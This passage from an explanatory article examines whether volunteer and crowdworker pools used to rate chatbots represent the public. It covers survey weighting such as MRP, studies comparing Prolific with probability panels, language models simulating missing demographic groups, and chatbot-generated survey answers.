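The best-known success is *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015), which used polls of 345,858 Xbox users from the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people under 30 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate. The unadjusted answers suggested a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

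The researchers divided voters by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote, which made 176,256 cells, or about one for every two respondents. Their model estimated an adjustment for each category, such as women or residents of Ohio, and pulled adjustments towards zero when they rested on few people. In a simplified version with *n* people in a category,

weight on the category's own answers = n / (n + k),

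where k is the variance between individuals divided by the variance between categories. Suppose k is 25 and people's other traits predict that 50% of a state's residents will support a candidate. If 8 of the 10 respondents from that state do, their answers get a weight of 10/35, and the estimate is about 59%. If 800 of 1,000 do, it is about 79%.

Wang and colleagues then weighted the cells using 2008 exit polls. On the day before the election, their estimate of Barack Obama's share of the two-party vote was off by 0.6 percentage points. The average error across the states and the District of Columbia was 2.5 points. Even for women 65 and over, who must have been rare on Xbox, their estimate of 49.5% was close to the 48.5% in the 2012 exit poll.

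This was one election, and the paper was published after it, though the weights used only data available beforehand. The method also had an unusual advantage, because party, ideology and past vote predict American votes so well that people within a cell disagree little. A conservative Republican who voted for John McCain in 2008 would probably have voted for Romney whether or not they owned an Xbox.

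Chatbot preferences have no equivalent predictor. HUMAINE used much the same method with age, ethnicity and politics, but demographic traits usually explain only a few percent of the variation in people's ratings. Most of the disagreement is therefore between people in the same cell, so an unusual set of volunteers can still bias the result.

### Weighting ordinary survey panels

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tested weighting on more typical samples. *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018) used over 30,000 interviews from three online panels that anyone could join. It compared the results with 24 figures from high-quality government surveys on subjects such as voting, family and personal finances.

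Although the panels had already applied the same demographic quotas, their unweighted estimates were off by 8.4 percentage points on average, and no weighting method reduced the average error below 6 points. The choice of traits mattered more than the method. Adding political traits, such as party and voter registration, to the usual demographic ones reduced the error by another 1.4 points. More complex methods beat raking, which adjusts the weights one trait at a time until the sample matches the population on all of them, by at most 0.3 points.

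The improvement was largest on the topics most relevant to the traits. For political engagement, the average error was 22.3 points without weights. Demographic weights reduced it by 2.9 points, and demographic and political weights together reduced it by 11.7, to 10.6. For personal finance, adding the political traits made the estimates slightly worse. Increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 people hardly helped. With raking, the average error stayed at 6.3 points while the apparent margin of error shrank from 1.8 points to 0.5.

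Mercer and colleagues didn't test MRP, so their results don't contradict the Xbox forecast. The results suggest that much of the forecast's accuracy came from its choice of political traits.

Random recruitment seems to work better, though not perfectly. Pew Research Center (2023) later gave the same questions to 29,937 Americans from three opt-in sources and three panels recruited by probability sampling. The opt-in samples had about twice as much error as the probability panels when compared with 28 government benchmarks, even after weighting.

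Verasight, a survey company, makes the fair objection that people who refuse to take part also bias probability samples. It cites an analysis of polls before the 2020 US election in which all 81 probability samples overestimated Joe Biden's support. In the survey for Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 87% of invited panel members took part, but the cumulative response rate, which also counts people who never joined the panel or later left it, was 3%. However, Pew's benchmark test included the effects of refusals, and the probability panels still had half the error.

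### Do crowdworkers and the public agree about AI?

Attitudes to AI are difficult to correct for by weighting because they may affect who joins the pool. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) asked people whether they would join a survey panel that combined humans and AI. Those likely to join averaged 3.63 on a measure of positive attitudes to AI, and those unlikely to join averaged 3.13. The two groups had similar levels of education, so matching a panel to the population on education wouldn't remove the difference. However, these were stated intentions, and people don't always act on them.

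Recruitment notices can make the bias worse. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) used a sample of Americans recruited on Prolific to match the population on age, sex and ethnicity. The researchers compared their participants with a Pew survey and concluded that they were probably more familiar with generative AI than the public. One likely reason was the study's title on Prolific, "Generative AI Perceptions and Attitudes", which would have attracted people interested in the subject.

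The most detailed comparison is by Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*. In late 2024, they gave the same survey to 1,510 Americans from Prolific, using its "Representative Sample" option, and to 1,099 from panels run by Ipsos and other companies.

| | Prolific | Ipsos |
|---|---|---|
| Have had a conversation with a robot or AI | 64% | 29% |
| Have had none of the listed experiences with robots or AI | 16% | 48% |
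| Work with AI | 31% | 19% |
| Believe that sentient AI already exists | 11% | 17% |
| Support a ban on developing sentient AI | 57% | 66% |

The samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions. The Prolific participants were also less worried about threats from AI than the Ipsos participants, with an average score of 4.47 compared with 4.72. Adjusting for age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI would widen this gap from 0.25 to about 0.35, because, according to the researchers' analysis, those traits should have made the Prolific group slightly more worried.

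The Ipsos participants were volunteers too, chosen to match the census on six traits. The comparison therefore shows that two online samples can disagree after demographic matching, but not which one is closer to the public. Some of the difference could come from careless answers in either sample. The majority view was the same in both samples, despite a nine-point gap in support for a ban.

GESIS's *Digital Technologies and Sampling* used a better reference, ALLBUS, a German national survey that selects people at random. It reports that in 2023, people recruited through Meta used ChatGPT slightly more than people recruited from ALLBUS. The small difference is reassuring, but the Meta recruits were social media users rather than crowdworkers, and ChatGPT was then less than two years old.

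More experience with AI may not change what people want from it. *PRISM-X* surveyed 530 of PRISM's participants again in September 2025. Since late 2023, the share using language models every day had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19.4% to 2.1%. Yet 92% agreed that the description of good AI behaviour they had written in 2023 still reflected their preferences. Seeing their old description may have encouraged them to agree, and nearly half edited it, mostly in small ways. Even so, this suggests that a pool with too many regular users may misrepresent the public's experience of AI more than its wishes for how AI should behave.

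Crowdworkers and a random sample did not answer the same questions about AI in any of these comparisons. Researchers can at least weight a pool by its members' use of AI, since good national figures now exist. Epoch AI (2026), for example, surveyed 2,015 American adults in October 2026 through a panel recruited from random addresses. Weighting could help with opinions that depend on experience with AI, but Pauketat and colleagues' results suggest that it won't correct the answers to every question.

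### How different would the missing people have to be?

A researcher can also test a result without collecting new data, by asking how different the missing people's answers would have to be to reverse it. Suppose a pool prefers model A 58% of the time but lacks the kinds of people who make up 40% of the population. If the pool is right about the other 60%, the result reverses only when the missing people prefer A less than

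(50% − 0.6 × 58%) / 0.4 = 38%

of the time. The table gives the same threshold for other results.

| Pool's preference for A | 20% of the population missing | 40% missing | 60% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 42% | 47% | 49% |
| 58% | 18% | 38% | 45% |
| 65% | Can't reverse | 28% | 40% |
| 75% | Can't reverse | 13% | 33% |

The researcher then has to judge whether such a low figure is plausible, partly by looking at the people in the pool who most resemble the missing ones. If the pool lacks people who never use chatbots, for example, the researcher can compare its daily users with its occasional ones. If 60% of daily users prefer A, a fall to 38% among non-users would be surprising if 56% of occasional users also prefer it, but not if only 45% do.

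An American leaderboard could be missing a large share of the population. SSRS's *More than half of Americans use AI chat weekly* (2026) reports that 52% of Americans had used a major AI platform in the past week. If all of a leaderboard's voters were weekly users, and 58% preferred A, the result would reverse if fewer than 41% of the other 48% of Americans preferred A. If the leaderboard is meant to describe only weekly users, these people aren't missing.

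The test assumes that the pool accurately reflects the people it is supposed to cover. If "missing" meant everyone outside the pool, which is nearly the whole country, a preference just below 50% among them would be enough to reverse the result. With 1,000 people, a result of 58% could also easily be 55% once chance is taken into account, which raises the threshold in the first example from 38% to about 43%.

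Researchers who know roughly how a pool is biased can discard some of the over-represented answers, as Meng suggests. Suppose 60% of a pool prefer A and the rest prefer B, and an earlier survey suggests that people who prefer A are about 1.5 times as likely to take part as people who prefer B. Keeping a random 70% of the A answers reduces A's share to 51%, close to the 50% that a ratio of 1.5 implies. This reduces the error as long as the true ratio is above about 1.2. However, it is hard to find an earlier survey similar enough to supply the ratio.

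### Language models in place of missing people

Asking a language model to answer as, say, an older woman without a degree is far cheaper than recruiting one. But the answers add information about the missing group only if the model can already accurately predict how that group differs from everyone else.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this with 23 open models and human ratings, including POPQUORN's ratings of offensiveness and politeness. Each model rated a text first with no instructions about identity, then as a member of a demographic group. The study compared both sets of rating probabilities with that group's actual ratings, using the same distance measure as OpinionQA.

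Without an assigned identity, the models' answers were closest to those of White and college-educated raters. Assigning an identity improved the match with raters for 10 of the 11 base models, which were trained only to predict text. Among the 12 models also trained to follow instructions, the match improved for five, worsened for five and stayed the same for two. When told to answer as a member of a group, instruction-trained models moved closer to White raters and to men, but further from Black and Asian raters and from women. The match worsened most on offensiveness. For Black raters, that change was equivalent to moving about 30% of the model's answers one step further away on the five-point scale.

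The next table shows how some groups differed from the average rater, and how assigning that identity moved the instruction-trained models.

| Group and task | Real difference, in points out of 5 | Change in the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Black raters, offensiveness | +0.21 | +0.32 |
| White raters, offensiveness | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.01 | +0.16 |
| Asian raters, politeness | −0.11 | +0.12 |

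Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the models follow stereotypes, such as the expectation that women take offence more easily. The evidence for women is fairly strong, because the data includes many women and their ratings were almost the same as the average. The claim that models exaggerate Black raters' views is less certain, because the published margins of error reflect differences between models, not between raters. With perhaps only 34 Black raters for offensiveness, the real difference could plausibly be from 0.04 to 0.38 points, a range that includes the models' 0.32.

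The models had at most 70 billion parameters, so today's leading models might do better. But in the study, larger models benefited no more than smaller ones from being told whom to represent.

*PRISM-X* tested simulated people on chatbot preferences. Its 530 participants compared four versions of a Llama model that researchers had adapted to users' preferences in different ways. GPT-4o then repeated the experiment in the role of each participant, using their demographics and their own descriptions of their values. In one setup, it ranked the models after reading the participant's real conversations, and in another, it ranked them after having its own conversations with them.

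| | Real people | GPT-4o, reading their conversations | GPT-4o, holding its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the participant's favourite model | 69% | 40% | 32% |
| Ranked the model in the first position best | 24% | 34% | 45% |
| Ranked the model in the last position best | 29% | 15% | 7% |

Choosing at random would give 25% in every row. In the first row, people's own scores and rankings gave the same favourite 69% of the time.

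The simulated participants were poor at predicting individual choices but nearly reproduced the overall ranking. They put all four models in the same order as people did when they held their own conversations, but swapped the top two, which people had ranked almost equally, when they read the real conversations. Shuffling the models' positions largely cancelled out GPT-4o's strong bias toward whichever came first, which could otherwise have decided the ranking.

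Simulated people also raised different subjects from real people. They tended to discuss familiar policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work, while only real people talked about abortion, Israel and Palestine, or recent news. The simulated conversations were also much more alike than the real ones, especially about emotional wellbeing. Since rankings depend partly on what people ask, these differences would affect the rankings even if the simulated judgments were perfect.

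Predicting the order of four models is also easier than replacing a missing group. GPT-4o had detailed profiles written by the people it imitated, but nobody has such profiles for people who never joined the pool. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) compared simulated Koreans with a real media survey and found average errors of 14 to 19 percentage points. If simulated answers for a missing 40% of the population were off by 15 points in one direction, the overall estimate would be off by 6 points.

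### Answers that no person wrote

*Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) points out that methods for making volunteer samples more representative assume that the answers are accurate. That assumption fails if a participant asks a chatbot to do the task or if software completes it with nobody involved.

Suppose people are evenly divided between models A and B, but 20% of the answers come from chatbots that choose A 90% of the time. A's share would be

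0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%.

If the chatbots' answers are spread evenly across ages and education levels, every cell has the same eight-point error, so no set of weights can remove it.

The problem may depend heavily on the platform. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same short survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, with about 50 people on each. Its checks flagged 8% of the Prolific participants and 83.7% of the Mechanical Turk participants for using a language model. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together. Chance can't explain a gap as large as the one between 8% and 83.7%, even with such small samples. The result also makes older replications of survey experiments on Mechanical Turk weaker evidence about its workers today.

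Approval ratings are poor protection. Everyone in that comparison had an approval rate above 98%, meaning researchers had accepted almost all of their earlier work. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, also found that researchers routinely approve AI-assisted work. If a few accounts produce most of this work, as their title suggests, removing them would solve much of the problem.

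People may not admit to using AI, so Sehgal and colleagues also measured its use indirectly. They asked 504 of 2,500 Prolific participants outright whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a study. The others saw lists of statements and reported only how many were true of them. With this method, researchers can add the sensitive statement to only some people's lists, and the difference in average counts between the two groups estimates the share of people it applies to. The question covered any past use, including use that a study allowed, so the answers don't measure how much work on Prolific breaks the rules.

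Other checks screen for automated participants. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a test in which 98% of Prolific participants passed a check involving a video, compared with 17% of 240 attempts by AI agents. A person who watches the video and then pastes the remaining questions into a chatbot would still pass.

Researchers need to remove these answers before weighting, because weighting can amplify them. In the example with 1,000 people, older non-graduates had a weight of 4. If 20 of the 100 respondents in that cell were bots, they would make up 2% of the pool but 8% of the weighted result.
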